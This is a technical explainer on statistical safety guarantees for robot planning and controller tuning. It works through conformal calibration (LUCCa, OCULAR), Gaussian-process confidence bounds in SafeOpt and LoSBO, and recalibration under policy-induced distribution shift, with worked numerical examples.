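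Wrong decisions are much more common when the true risk is close to the limit. The planner accepts a passage with a 6% risk for 28% of calibration sets and rejects one with a 4% risk for 36%. A calibration-conditional guarantee requires a larger margin. Using the 98th smallest error instead of the 95th reduces the chance of accepting a passage with a risk above 5% to at most 3.9%, but the planner then rejects a passage with a 4% risk for 91% of calibration sets. More calibration runs would reduce both kinds of error.

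### Calibrating a learned dynamics model

A planner compares many actions in many places, and a single margin can be too small in some places and too large in others. Suppose the engineer pools equal numbers of runs from the passage and the detour and divides each error by the model's predicted spread. The predicted spread of 0.05 m on the detour is correct, but the predicted 0.3 m in the passage is half the true value. The 95th percentile of the pooled ratios is about 2.6, so the margins are 0.78 m in the passage and 0.13 m on the detour. Errors exceed the margin in 9.6% of runs through the passage and 0.5% of runs on the detour, which averages to the promised 5%.

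Marques and Berenson's region-by-region calibration, a method called LUCCa, avoids this. The dynamics model predicts the next state as a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. The score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures the error relative to the predicted spread in each direction:

d = √( (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ) )

Here s is the state that actually followed. If the model were correct, d² would have a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each coordinate of the state. LUCCa takes the conformal threshold q from the calibration scores and multiplies the covariance by

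ξ = q² / χ²

where χ² is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-squared distribution. With four coordinates and α = 10%, that quantile is 7.78. If q is 4, then ξ is 2.06, and the model's variance has to roughly double.

LUCCa chooses the regions by fitting a decision tree to part of the calibration data, grouping states and actions where the model had similar scores. It uses the remaining transitions to set a separate ξ for each group. At α = 10%, each group needs at least nine of these remaining transitions for a finite threshold.

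The guarantee covers the first step of a plan, which starts from a measured state, as the calibration transitions did. From the second step on, the prediction starts from another prediction, and its errors can accumulate. Marques and Berenson extend the guarantee to later steps under further assumptions:

- The approximate model is linear with Gaussian noise, although the real system need not be.
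- The robot has at least as many independent control inputs as state coordinates, and enough control authority to use them.
- The planner acts as a feedback controller that corrects each deviation from the plan in a single step.

The proof uses one scaling factor for all states, so it does not give local guarantees for later steps. It also bounds the risk at each step separately rather than over the whole plan.

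LUCCa was tested on a double integrator, a simulated point that moves in a plane and whose inputs set its acceleration. The system has four state coordinates (two positions and two velocities) but only two inputs, so it does not meet the second condition. In some areas it responded 1.3 times as strongly as the model predicted, to imitate a slippery floor. In four tests, accelerating and braking from each of two starting states, the calibrated regions contained at least 90% of 2,500 sampled outcomes at every step of the plan. The uncalibrated regions contained far fewer in the slippery area. The results for later steps are encouraging, but they are measurements from only these four cases.

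The planner with LUCCa collided once in 120 navigation runs, 30 on each of four maps. Without calibration, it collided in 30% to 83% of runs, depending on the map. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. However, 30 runs without a collision on one map only establish, with 95% confidence, that the collision risk there is at most 9.5%.

The planner uses cost penalties instead of a hard constraint. It adds 100,000 to the cost if a predicted region overlaps an obstacle, and it also adds 1.8 times the sum of the calibrated variances. The second term is an uncertainty penalty like those described earlier, and Marques and Berenson observed that it slowed the robot where the model was poor. Because calibration both enlarges the regions and increases the penalty, the experiment does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

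The one-step guarantee cannot explain the low collision rate either. Successful runs on the corridor map took 386 steps on average, and a 10% miss rate per step would allow the robot to leave its predicted region about 39 times in such a run. Most of these misses would be harmless, because leaving the region does not necessarily cause a collision, but the guarantee gives no useful limit on collision risk over the whole run.

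### Calibration from camera images

LUCCa's regions depend on the robot's position on a particular map, so a new building needs new calibration data. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) uses camera images instead of position. Its method, OCULAR, projects an image with distances and surface labels onto the ground in front of the robot. A neural network then compresses the result, to six numbers in the planar tests. The decision tree groups transitions by these numbers together with the velocity and the action. Data from several icy roads can therefore help calibrate the model for another icy road.

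The OCULAR experiments used four flat maps with slippery areas. For each test map, OCULAR used calibration data only from the other three, while the competing conformal methods had data from the test map itself. The target coverage was 90%.

| Method | Coverage where the model is right | Coverage on slippery areas | Navigation runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 90% | 6% | 0–33% |
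| One scaling factor | 100% | 62–72% | 0% |
| LUCCa | 91% | 93–94% | 100% |
| OCULAR | 91% | 91–94% | 100% |

A navigation run counted only if the robot also reached all its goals. The average for the single scaling factor is misleading, because its regions had 40 to 53 times the necessary volume on surfaces that the model described correctly but were too small on slippery surfaces. OCULAR also reached the 90% target on three snowy road junctions in a more realistic simulator, with coverage of 90.1% to 91.5%.

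The guarantee again covers one step, and it requires transitions on the new map to be exchangeable with those on the old ones. OCULAR had 176,000 to 242,000 transitions in the planar tests, but they came from three maps. If maps differ in ways the camera does not capture, such as how slippery the ice is, the number of maps matters more than the number of transitions. The calibration and test transitions both came from a regular grid of positions, velocities and actions. A planner visits some of these combinations much more often than others, so coverage along its routes may differ from the figures in the table.

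Marques and Berenson report that some settings of the neural network and decision tree give coverage below the target. One likely reason is that a poor grouping puts ice and dry road together, which brings back the problem of using a single factor. They also assume perfect perception, and the simulators provided the true distances and labels. The 2026 paper prints the scaling factor as q/χ², without the square that the proof requires. With the earlier numbers, using the printed formula would shrink the variance by about half instead of doubling it.

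### When no plan meets the constraint

In the OCULAR experiments, the planner with the single scaling factor never completed a run without a collision, even though its regions were usually far too large. Every plan it considered overlapped an obstacle, so the collision penalty no longer separated good plans from bad ones. The planner chose mainly by distance to the goal, and the robot drove into obstacles. A larger margin can therefore increase risk if the engineer has not decided what the robot should do when no plan is valid.

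Replanning can leave the robot without a valid plan even when every prediction region is correct. Suppose the planner first predicts that a pedestrian will be 3.0 m along a crossing in two seconds, with a margin of 1.0 m. The region runs from 2.0 to 4.0 m, and the robot plans to pass at 1.9 m. Half a second later, the prediction for the same moment is 2.2 m with a margin of 0.8 m, so the region now runs from 1.4 to 3.0 m and includes the robot's planned position. If the pedestrian ends up at 2.1 m, both regions contained the true position, but the robot may already have been moving too fast to find another valid plan when the region changed. Lindemann and colleagues argue that such cases should be uncommon because the regions shrink as the moment approaches, but a smaller region can still invalidate the current plan if its centre moves, as it does here.

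Their theorem does not cover episodes in which the planner runs out of valid plans, and they specify no fallback. For the whole system, the bound becomes

P(violation) ≤ α + P(no valid plan at some step, and a violation in the same episode)

The second term depends on the fallback. The first is the joint probability that the planner always finds a valid plan and a violation still occurs. If the planner always finds a valid plan in only 20% of episodes, all the violations that α = 5% permits could occur in that 20%, and a quarter of those episodes could end in a violation.

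When no plan meets the required confidence, a planner can lower it until one does. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) makes this adjustment automatically. The robot keeps moving, but the promised safety level depends on how crowded the scene is and is lowest where the robot has the least room. The rank argument holds for a confidence level chosen in advance, so it does not directly cover one chosen after looking at the predictions. The paper also uses Boole's inequality to bound the risk along a whole route, but with 50 steps at 95% confidence each, the bound is 250%, which is uninformative.

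Another response is to turn the constraint into a penalty. Strawn and colleagues trained a neural network to modify an existing controller's actions, penalizing it for entering the conformal regions. In 1,000 simulated runs among four other agents, this reduced collisions from 49 to 10 but increased the average time to the goal from 7.5 to 8.3 seconds. Strawn and colleagues acknowledge that the network may not achieve the exact coverage because it solves the constrained problem only approximately. Ten collisions in 1,000 runs match their 1% target, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true risk is 1.7%.

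To keep the guarantee, the engineer can require every plan to end with the robot stopped somewhere it can safely stay. If the planner later finds no valid plan, the robot finishes its last valid one. This fallback relies on predictions several steps ahead, so their regions must be valid too. With 60 planning times and predictions up to 10 steps ahead, there are about 600 regions, and dividing a 5% risk among them would require 11,999 calibration episodes. Using a single score, the largest scaled error over all planning times and prediction steps, again requires only 19. The total risk is then at most α, provided that the first plan is valid, the robot follows its plans exactly and the pedestrians do not react to it.

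The robot in the two-route example can use the detour as its fallback only until it enters the passage. After that, it must be able to stop, and the space it needs includes its braking distance. Some machines have no safe resting state. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its plans must end in a maneuver it can sustain for as long as its fuel lasts, such as a holding circle.

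## Confidence bounds from Gaussian process models

Conformal margins and test counts require recorded runs, which an engineer tuning a controller on a real machine doesn't have at the start. Collecting them means trying settings on the machine, and an unsafe setting can break it. To judge a setting before trying it, the engineer has to extrapolate from those already tried, which requires an assumption about how quickly the system's behaviour can change from one setting to another. In a Gaussian process model, the kernel encodes that assumption.

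### From a band to a guarantee

Let f be the unknown function, for example the clearance a robot keeps from a wall at each speed. After t measurements, the model gives a mean μₜ(x) and a standard deviation σₜ(x) at every input x. A band of β standard deviations around the mean becomes a guarantee if β is large enough that

P( |f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ βₜσₜ(x) for every x and every t ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here f is fixed, and only the measurement noise is random. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) explain in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that a Bayesian posterior interval does not provide this kind of guarantee. A 95% posterior interval has 95% coverage on average over functions drawn from the prior, and only at one input at a time. At 100 inputs far enough apart to be independent, the probability that all 100 intervals hold is only 0.6%.

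The guarantee requires two assumptions. The first is that f belongs to the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) and has a norm of at most B. The RKHS contains the functions that one can build by adding up copies of the kernel centred at different points,

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with ‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)

and the limits of such sums. The norm ‖f‖ is large for functions that are tall or change abruptly. With the common squared exponential kernel, a function that falls from 1 to −1 over one length scale (the distance over which the kernel expects values to stay similar) has a norm of at least 2.25. If it falls over a tenth of that distance, the norm is at least 20.

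The second assumption is that the noise is R-sub-Gaussian, which means that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation R. Formally, given all earlier measurements, the noise ε satisfies E[exp(sε)] ≤ exp(R²s²/2) for every real number s. Zero-mean noise meets this condition if it is Gaussian with standard deviation R or if its magnitude never exceeds R.

Under these assumptions, the following multiplier is large enough:

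β = B + (R/√λ) × √( ln det(I + K/λ) − 2 ln δ )

- K is the matrix of kernel values between the inputs measured so far, and I is the identity matrix of the same size.
- λ is the noise variance that the user enters in the Gaussian process formulas. It has nothing to do with the penalty weight λ of earlier sections, and it need not equal the true noise variance.
- δ is the probability, over the noise, that the band fails at any input at any time.

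In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) obtain this formula from Abbasi-Yadkori's doctoral thesis. One of their equations counts the ln det term twice, which makes the band wider but still valid.

The two parts of β correspond to two sources of error. The predicted mean at x is a weighted sum of the measurements. Without noise, its error would be at most Bσ(x). Noise adds at most σ(x)/√λ times a number that depends on the noise and the measured inputs but not on x, so bounding this number covers every x at once. A martingale inequality, which applies to running sums of unpredictable errors, bounds it at every time with a total failure probability of δ. The engineer may choose each input after seeing the earlier results, so the data need not be exchangeable.

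The earlier example has a single measurement, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.01. If R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, B = 2 and δ = 1%, the log determinant is 4.6 and −2 ln δ is 9.2, so β is 2 + √13.8, or about 5.7.

Earlier versions of the theorem used the maximum information gain instead of the determinant. The maximum information gain is a worst case over all the data the algorithm might have collected, so it is hard to compute and makes the band wider. The determinant can be computed directly from the data actually collected.

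### Choosing the next experiment

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses the band to tune a system without trying unsafe settings. A setting x is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. The algorithm also needs at least one setting known to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, which is a limit on how much f can change per unit of distance between settings. It then repeats five steps:

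1. Fit the Gaussian process to all results so far and compute the lower edge of the band at each setting.
2. Add every setting x′ for which some setting x already in the safe set has lower edge(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.
3. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those that might help to enlarge the set.
4. Of these, try the one with the widest band.
5. Record the result and start again.

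If the band holds everywhere, every setting added to the safe set is safe. The probability that the tuning run contains an unsafe trial is therefore at most δ, however many trials it has. By contrast, an engineer who certifies each new controller by counting violations has to split δ among the attempts.

Suppose the engineer tunes the robot's speed through the passage, and the clearance must stay above 0.1 m. At 0.5 m/s, the model's mean clearance is 0.35 m, with a standard deviation of 0.03 m, and clearance falls by at most 0.4 m for each extra m/s. With β = 5.7, the lower edge is 0.18 m and the robot may go 0.2 m/s faster. With β = 2, the lower edge is 0.29 m and the robot may go 0.475 m/s faster, more than twice the increase allowed with β = 5.7 on the same data.

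The guarantee covers f, the value without noise. If the variation between runs comes from the distance sensor, this is the value the engineer wants. If it comes from a slipping wheel, the robot can get closer to the wall than f(x) in some runs, even when the guarantee holds.

### Tubes that end in a safe place

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, use the band inside a predictive controller. They split the dynamics into a known model and an unknown error, and a Gaussian process learns the error. The planner then computes a tube, a chain of ellipsoids that contains the future states:

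1. Start from the measured state, which is a single point.
2. Pass the current ellipsoid through a linear approximation of the model.
3. Enlarge the result by βσ and by a bound on the error of the approximation.
4. Repeat for each step of the plan.
5. Accept the plan only if every ellipsoid lies within the permitted states and the last one lies within a known safe region.

Each planned action includes a feedback correction, which pulls the state back towards the centre of the ellipsoid and stops the tube from growing too fast. In a simplified one-dimensional case, each step shrinks the tube's half-width to 80% of its previous value and then adds βσ. With σ = 0.02 m, the half-width after five steps is 0.13 m for β = 2 and 0.38 m for β = 5.7.

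Each plan ends in the safe region, where a backup controller can keep the system within its limits forever. If the planner finds no new plan, the system finishes the last valid one and then switches to the backup controller. Koller and colleagues prove that the system satisfies its constraints at all future times with probability at least 1 − δ.

A single δ can cover an unlimited time because the system is deterministic. Only the measurements are noisy, and the unknown error is a fixed function. If the band contains that function, the state stays in the tube at all later times. A system with new random disturbances at every step, such as a robot flying in gusts, would need a further argument.

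In their experiments, Koller and colleagues replaced the proven β with 2 because the theoretical value can be conservative. They also used the true dynamics to design the simulated pendulum's backup controller, though these would be unavailable for an unknown system. Over 300 trials, exploration was slow with one-step plans because the pendulum could go only one step outside the safe region. Four-step plans worked best. With five steps, the uncertainty at the end of the plan was so large that the planner became too cautious.

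### What happens with a constant multiplier

Replacing the proven value of β with a smaller constant is common. Fiedler and colleagues list published work with β = 2, 3 or 4, and they know of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that used a proven value. If λ equals the noise variance and δ is 5%, the square root in the formula is at least 2.45, so a constant of 2 is below the proven value even with B = 0. But the proven value is sufficient, not necessary, so a smaller constant may still work for a particular function.

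To find out how often the band fails with β = 2, they generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10. For each function they drew 10,000 data sets, each with 100 inputs sampled uniformly from 0 to 1 and Gaussian noise of variance 0.01. They fitted a Gaussian process with the correct kernel to each data set and checked on a fine grid from −2 to 2 whether the whole function lay within the band. On average across the functions, the function left the band in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation of 3,882.

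Three quarters of the checked interval therefore contained no data. The length scale was about 0.14, so the model returns to its prior more than a few tenths away from the data, and the band there runs from about −2 to 2. A function with norm 10 can reach 10 in that region. Whether it leaves the band there depends on the function and hardly at all on the data set, which is consistent with the large standard deviation. With a mean of 2,727, the standard deviation could be at most about 4,450, which would occur if every function failed either always or never.

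The test is a fair check of the theorem, which covers every input, but it shows little about how reliable the band is near the data. The journal version by Fiedler and colleagues reports the same counts, but its main text describes the functions as defined on the interval from 0 to 1. If that description is correct, the failures occurred within the range of the data and are more worrying.

The second test is closer to practice, because SafeOpt chose its own inputs. The safety threshold was slightly below each function's average value, and the Lipschitz constant was computed from the function's true slope, with 10% added. With β = 2, SafeOpt tried an unsafe input in an average of 3.95% of runs across 100 functions. For the worst function, it did so in 2,862 of 10,000 runs (28.62%). The paper's text describes this only as the result for one random function, but its table of results lists it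 as the worst case.

### A valid multiplier and its price

SafeOpt's theorem applies again when the proven formula replaces the constant. Fiedler and colleagues call this version Real-β-SafeOpt and set δ = 1%. They compared it with β = 2 on the same 100 functions, using the correct norm bound of 10 and two wrong ones. The table also includes LoSBO, an alternative that does not use the norm. Performance is the share of the possible improvement over the safety threshold that the final setting achieved.

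| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.018% | 90.90% |

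The theorem limits the failure probability for each function separately, so an average over functions can mislead. In the row for B = 2.5, the average is 0.86%, which is below δ, but one function failed in 13.38% of runs. The correct B removed the violations but prevented almost a third of the runs from starting, probably because the wide band left no new setting that the algorithm could certify. Doubling B to be safe prevented two thirds of the runs from starting.

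An engineer therefore needs a fairly accurate B, and nobody has a good way to get one. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues hoped that B could be derived from knowledge of the application, but left the method to future work. Three years later, they reviewed the known formulas for the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a number. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeat this conclusion for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. Measurements can't supply B either. Two noise-free values of f imply a minimum norm, as in the example of the function that falls from 1 to −1, and more data can raise that minimum. But no amount of data gives an upper bound, because f could still have a narrow spike between any two measured points.

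The kernel must also be correct, or wrong only in a way that keeps the bound valid. With the squared exponential kernel, the guarantee still holds if the length scale is too short, because the assumed functions can then vary more than the real one. The guarantee can fail if the length scale is too long. Fiedler and colleagues tested this in 2021 with a true length scale of 0.2 and a model length scale of 0.5. For δ = 1%, 6 of 50 functions left the band more often than δ allows, and for δ = 0.01%, 13 did.

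They also derived a band that remains valid when the kernel is wrong by a known amount. This band contained every function in every repetition, but its average width was about 95. The test functions had a norm of 2, which keeps their values between −2 and 2, so the band was no help in deciding what is safe.

The same tests gave average β values between 4.2 and 5.0 with a correct kernel, which suggested that valid bands need not be much wider than those based on the usual constants. However, the 2021 formula leaves out the factor 1/√λ. If λ equals the simulated noise variance of 0.25, the full formula gives at least 6.9 for δ = 1%, whereas the paper reports 4.45.

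In 2024, Fiedler and colleagues repeated the length-scale test within SafeOpt, with a different kernel and a length scale four times too long. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs but in 9.43% of runs for the worst function. The overall rate can't exceed the worst function's rate, so at least one figure must be wrong, but both are far above the 1% limit.

### Relying on a Lipschitz constant alone

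LoSBO, short for Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. After trying setting x and measuring y, it adds every setting x′ for which

y − E − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h

Here E is the largest possible measurement error. The true value at x is at least y − E, and the function can fall by at most L per unit of distance, so x′ must be safe. If L and E are correct, LoSBO never tries an unsafe setting, and the guarantee involves no probability. The Gaussian process still helps choose which safe setting to try next, but the engineer can tune β freely because a bad value only slows the search.

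For the robot in the passage, a measured clearance of 0.35 m and an E of 0.02 m would allow the speed to rise by 0.575 m/s. This step is even larger than with β = 2, and it depends entirely on the slope limit L of 0.4 m per m/s. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physics or a detailed simulation. A slope limit is easier to discuss with an engineer than an RKHS norm, but it can still be wrong. If the wheels start to slip above 0.8 m/s, clearance may fall much faster there than at any speed the robot has tried. Estimating L from experiments has the same weakness as measuring safety directly, because the function may be steepest at unsafe settings.

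The researchers computed L from the true function, so LoSBO's zero violations in the table confirm the proof but do not show that an engineer can find L. SafeOpt had the same L, so the comparison between the two is fair. LoSBO performed best in these tests, but there is no proof that it will find the best reachable setting.

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so no choice of E is strictly correct for it. If E is four standard deviations, the chance that the error exceeds E in the dangerous direction is 0.003% per trial. Over 20 trials the chance is at most 0.06%, which an engineer can state as the δ of the tuning run. Fiedler and colleagues recommend considering twice the maximum noise for a different reason. A safe setting close to the threshold can give a measurement below it, and the false alarm may trigger a costly emergency stop.

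SafeOpt and LoSBO both search a grid of settings, which becomes impractical beyond about three tuning parameters. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB avoids the grid by searching a ball around each tried setting, with the same safety rule, and has been tested on functions with up to ten parameters. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2026) describes it as common to restrict experiments to regions that are safe with high probability under the Gaussian process model.

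### Allowing a set rate of failures

If neither B nor L is available, an engineer who can tolerate some unsafe trials can set the multiplier from the trial results. Zhang, Park and Simeone's SAFE-BOCP does this with online conformal prediction, which adjusts the margin after every trial, whereas split conformal prediction sets it once from calibration data.

A simple form of the idea keeps a running score z, which starts at zero. After each trial,

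new z = old z + η × (v − α)

where v is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate, and η is a step size. The multiplier β grows with z. When z reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and the algorithm may try only the settings known to be safe from the start until z falls again. The score can therefore never exceed 1 + η(1 − α). Adding up all the updates shows that the number of unsafe trials among the first T is at most

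αT + 1/η + 1 − α

With α = 10% and η = 2, this allows at most 11 unsafe trials in 100, or 3 in 20. The limit is deterministic and holds in every run, for any function and any kernel. It requires that the engineer can tell without error whether each trial was unsafe, and that the starting settings are safe.

The drawback is that the algorithm learns from its failures. A limit of 3 crashes in 20 trials may suit a small robot that bumps into foam blocks, but it is useless for a machine that the first crash would destroy. The bound also doesn't limit the risk of the next trial, which can be high if earlier trials went well.

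### Constants on real hardware

Constant multipliers have worked in practice. Researchers have used them in SafeOpt and its relatives to tune quadrotors, deep brain stimulation and a particle accelerator. Real performance functions may well be smoother than random functions with a norm of 10, and engineers who know a machine can choose a cautious constant. Fiedler and colleagues accept that a constant can be a useful heuristic, but they object that SafeOpt is for tasks where no unsafe trial is acceptable, so engineers cannot find a good constant by trial and error.

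A record of successful tuning runs is also weaker evidence than it may seem. In the simulations with β = 2, an average of 3.95% of runs failed. A method with that failure rate has a 45% chance of completing 20 runs without a failure. If 20 runs on comparable machines all succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 13.9%. Published successes are also unlikely to be a random sample of all attempts.

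An engineer can make the choice of β less critical by adding a physical interlock, such as a tether for a drone or a sensor that cuts a robot's motors near a wall. If the interlock works at every setting the algorithm might try, a β that is too small causes extra stops instead of crashes. In the passage, a robot that brakes at 1 m/s² and has a sensor that triggers 0.1 m from the wall can stop in time only if it approaches the wall at less than about 0.45 m/s, even with no delay in the sensor or brakes. The engineer therefore has to limit the speed towards the wall before tuning begins, and base that limit on the measured braking distance, not the learned model.

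## When the controller changes the data it was calibrated on

SafeOpt can choose each experiment after seeing the earlier results, because its guarantee does not require exchangeable data. A conformal margin is valid only if the next episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, and using the margin can break that condition.

Suppose a delivery robot crosses a square full of pedestrians, at first keeping 2 m away from everyone's predicted path. People ignore it and walk almost exactly as predicted, so the engineer calculates a small margin from these episodes and gives it to the planner. With this margin, the robot passes much closer to people, who now stop or step aside, so the predictions are less accurate than they were in the calibration episodes.

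This is called policy-induced distribution shift, and it can also happen without pedestrians. With a smaller margin, a robot may drive faster or steer harder, and its dynamics model may be less accurate then. The engineer could freeze the new controller and count violations in fresh episodes, but that means running it before anyone knows whether it is safe.

### How recalibration goes wrong

The obvious remedy is to recalibrate after every change. Suppose that when the planner uses a margin of r metres, the pedestrians stay within 1.5 − 0.5r metres of their predicted paths in 95% of episodes. Reducing the margin by 10 cm then increases this 95% error bound by 5 cm. The table shows what happens when an engineer measures the bound exactly in each round of episodes and uses it as the next margin.

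| Round | Margin the planner uses | Margin it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 m | 0.50 m |
| 2 | 0.50 m | 1.25 m |
| 3 | 1.25 m | 0.88 m |
| 4 | 0.88 m | 1.06 m |
| 5 | 1.06 m | 0.97 m |

Each measurement is correct for the controller that produced it, but the margin is too small in rounds 2 and 4. The swings get smaller because the pedestrians' reaction changes the error by less than the margin changed, and the margin approaches 1 m, where the planner uses exactly the margin it needs. If each 10 cm taken off the margin added more than 10 cm to the error, the swings would grow.

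Researchers have proposed several ways to deal with this, which differ in what the engineer has to know and in what the guarantee covers.

| Approach | What the engineer needs | What the guarantee limits |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the margin to cover the reaction | a bound on how strongly people or the machine respond to a new policy | the risk of the next policy, before it runs |
| Keep the new policy close to a safe one | data from the safe policy, and the action probabilities of both | the average loss of the new policy |
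| Correct the margin after each miss | a way to detect every miss | the share of misses over a long run |

### Adding a bound on the reaction

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues work in rounds:

1. Run the present controller in n episodes and record the largest distance between a pedestrian's predicted and actual position in each.
2. Compute a calibration-conditional threshold q from these scores.
3. Enlarge q by the most that the next change of controller could add to a score.
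4. Plan with the enlarged margin and start the next round.

The second step uses Vovk's crude correction. With δ = 5% and 1,000 episodes, it lowers the target risk from α = 10% to 6.1%, so q is the 939th smallest score.

The third step needs a sensitivity S. Consider two episodes in which the pedestrian starts in the same place with the same intentions, but the car follows different policies. If no action differs by more than d, the pedestrian's position may differ by at most S × d at any time. The next margin must therefore satisfy

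new r ≥ q + S × (largest change in any action)

The right side depends on the new policy, which depends on the new margin. To break this circle, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that changing the margin by one metre changes each action by at most L. With κ = S × L (unrelated to the penalty weight κ in earlier sections), it is enough that

new r ≥ q + κ × |new r − old r|

If q is below the old margin, the margin can shrink, and the smallest solution is

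new r = (q + κ × old r) / (1 + κ)

If q is above the old margin, the margin has to grow, and the smallest solution is

new r = (q − κ × old r) / (1 − κ)

The second formula requires κ < 1. Otherwise, each centimetre added to the margin could add a centimetre or more to the error, and the margin might never be large enough to cover it.

In the square, κ is 0.5. After the first round, the formula gives a margin of (0.5 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5 = 1 m, which is exactly what the planner needs. If the engineer underestimates κ as 0.25, the new margin is 0.8 m, but the planner then needs 1.1 m. If the engineer overestimates κ as 0.9, the margin is 1.21 m, which is wider than necessary but safe, and later rounds reduce it.

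In each round, the theorem guarantees that the next policy has a risk of at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, provided that the first margin is already safe and the planner finds a valid plan. Because δ applies to each round separately, Boole's inequality gives no useful joint guarantee for 20 rounds with δ = 5%. Setting δ to 0.25% in each round would keep the total at 5%, and with 1,000 episodes per round it would only move q from the 939th to the 955th smallest score. Collecting the data on a real road is dangerous, though, because a 10% risk limit allows about 100 violations in each round of 1,000 episodes.

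The planner also chooses its entire action sequence before the episode begins, so the car cannot brake in response when a pedestrian does something unexpected. Lindemann and colleagues' planner observes the pedestrians again at every step, but its proof assumes that they do not react to the robot.

### Where the sensitivity comes from

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive a formula for S from limits on how strongly the next state depends on the present state and action. The value it gives can grow exponentially with episode length. In their car–pedestrian simulation, a pedestrian walks at a steady speed and the car's presence pushes the pedestrian away, more strongly at short distances. If the units are metres and seconds and the two never come closer than 0.8 m, the formula gives an S of about 190 for a five-second episode. With that S, changing the car's velocity by 0.1 m/s could shift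 the pedestrian by up to 19 m, although it would change the car's final position by only 0.5 m.

They therefore suggest estimating S and L from data, by running the planner with various margins and taking the steepest change between any two. Under certain conditions on the data, the estimate is an upper bound with a known probability, and its failure probability adds to δ. But the engineer has to run controllers with uncertified margins and compare episodes in which the pedestrians have the same intentions. A simulator can ensure this by replaying the same random numbers for both controllers, but the engineer can't do the same with real pedestrians.

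### Tube coverage and collisions

The car–pedestrian study used α = 10%, δ = 5% and 1,000 episodes per round. By design, the predictor did not model the pedestrian's reaction to the car. When the planner used the enlarged margin, the margin started at its largest permitted value and settled near 0.78 m, while the planner's cost fell. Tube coverage, the share of episodes in which the pedestrian stays within the margin of the predicted path for the whole episode, remained at the target.

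Naive recalibration used q directly as the next margin. Its tube coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the margin stabilised, as in the square example. Two other rules never updated q. Their margins of about 0.54 m let the car reach its goal at a lower cost, but their tube coverage also fell to nearly zero.

Leaving the tube does not necessarily cause a collision. In this simulation, the pedestrian's reaction always pushes them away from the car, so many of the large prediction errors probably increased the distance between the two. The same loss of coverage would be much more dangerous if the pedestrian tended to step in front of a slowing car. The study is therefore good evidence that naive recalibration can invalidate a prediction region, but weaker evidence about how often this causes crashes.

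In the second study, one simulated quadcopter had to reach its goal among five others. It avoided collisions in every test episode under all four rules tested, including naive recalibration. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions in training and changed their behaviour little when the first one changed its margin. With the enlarged margin, the radius fell from 8 m to about 1 m and the reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68, the highest of the four. This is evidence of better performance, but the experiment can't show which rule is safer.

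This study sets κ to 0.6 without showing how that value was obtained. If 0.6 is a valid bound, the safety theorem applies, but the convergence theorem does not, because it requires κ < 1/3. In general, apart from sampling error, the distance from the final margin changes by a factor of at most 2κ/(1 − κ) per round, which is 3 for κ = 0.6. While the margin is shrinking, however, the factor is 2κ/(1 + κ), or 0.75, so the steady fall in the experiment is consistent with the algebra, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

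The study also has a problem with joint coverage. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compute a separate threshold for each of the five other quadcopters and use the largest, "so that safety holds simultaneously for all agents". The largest threshold covers each quadcopter separately in at least 90% of episodes, but different quadcopters can leave their tubes in different episodes. Boole's inequality guarantees only that all five stay inside in at least 50% of episodes. The five failure probabilities of 5% add up to 25%.

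The actual coverage was probably much better. With 200 calibration episodes per round, the correction for δ makes each threshold the 198th smallest score. On average over calibration sets, each quadcopter exceeds its threshold in at most 1.5% of episodes, so all five stay within their thresholds in at least 92.5%. This marginal guarantee is weaker than the calibration-conditional one in the theorem. The simple way to get the stronger guarantee is to give each episode one score, the largest error of any of the five quadcopters.

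### Barrier and Lyapunov controllers

*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2026) applies the same update to errors in the machine's own dynamics model. A control barrier function, h, is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller lets h fall no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, so its fall slows as it approaches zero and it never becomes negative. A control Lyapunov function is used similarly for stability. It measures how far the system is from a target state, and the controller makes it decrease continually.

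Both conditions use the model's predicted rate of change, so the controller allows for a model error of up to r. To set r, the engineer can record the largest model error in each calibration episode and compute a conformal threshold from those errors. But the new controller visits different states and chooses different actions, for which the model may be less accurate.
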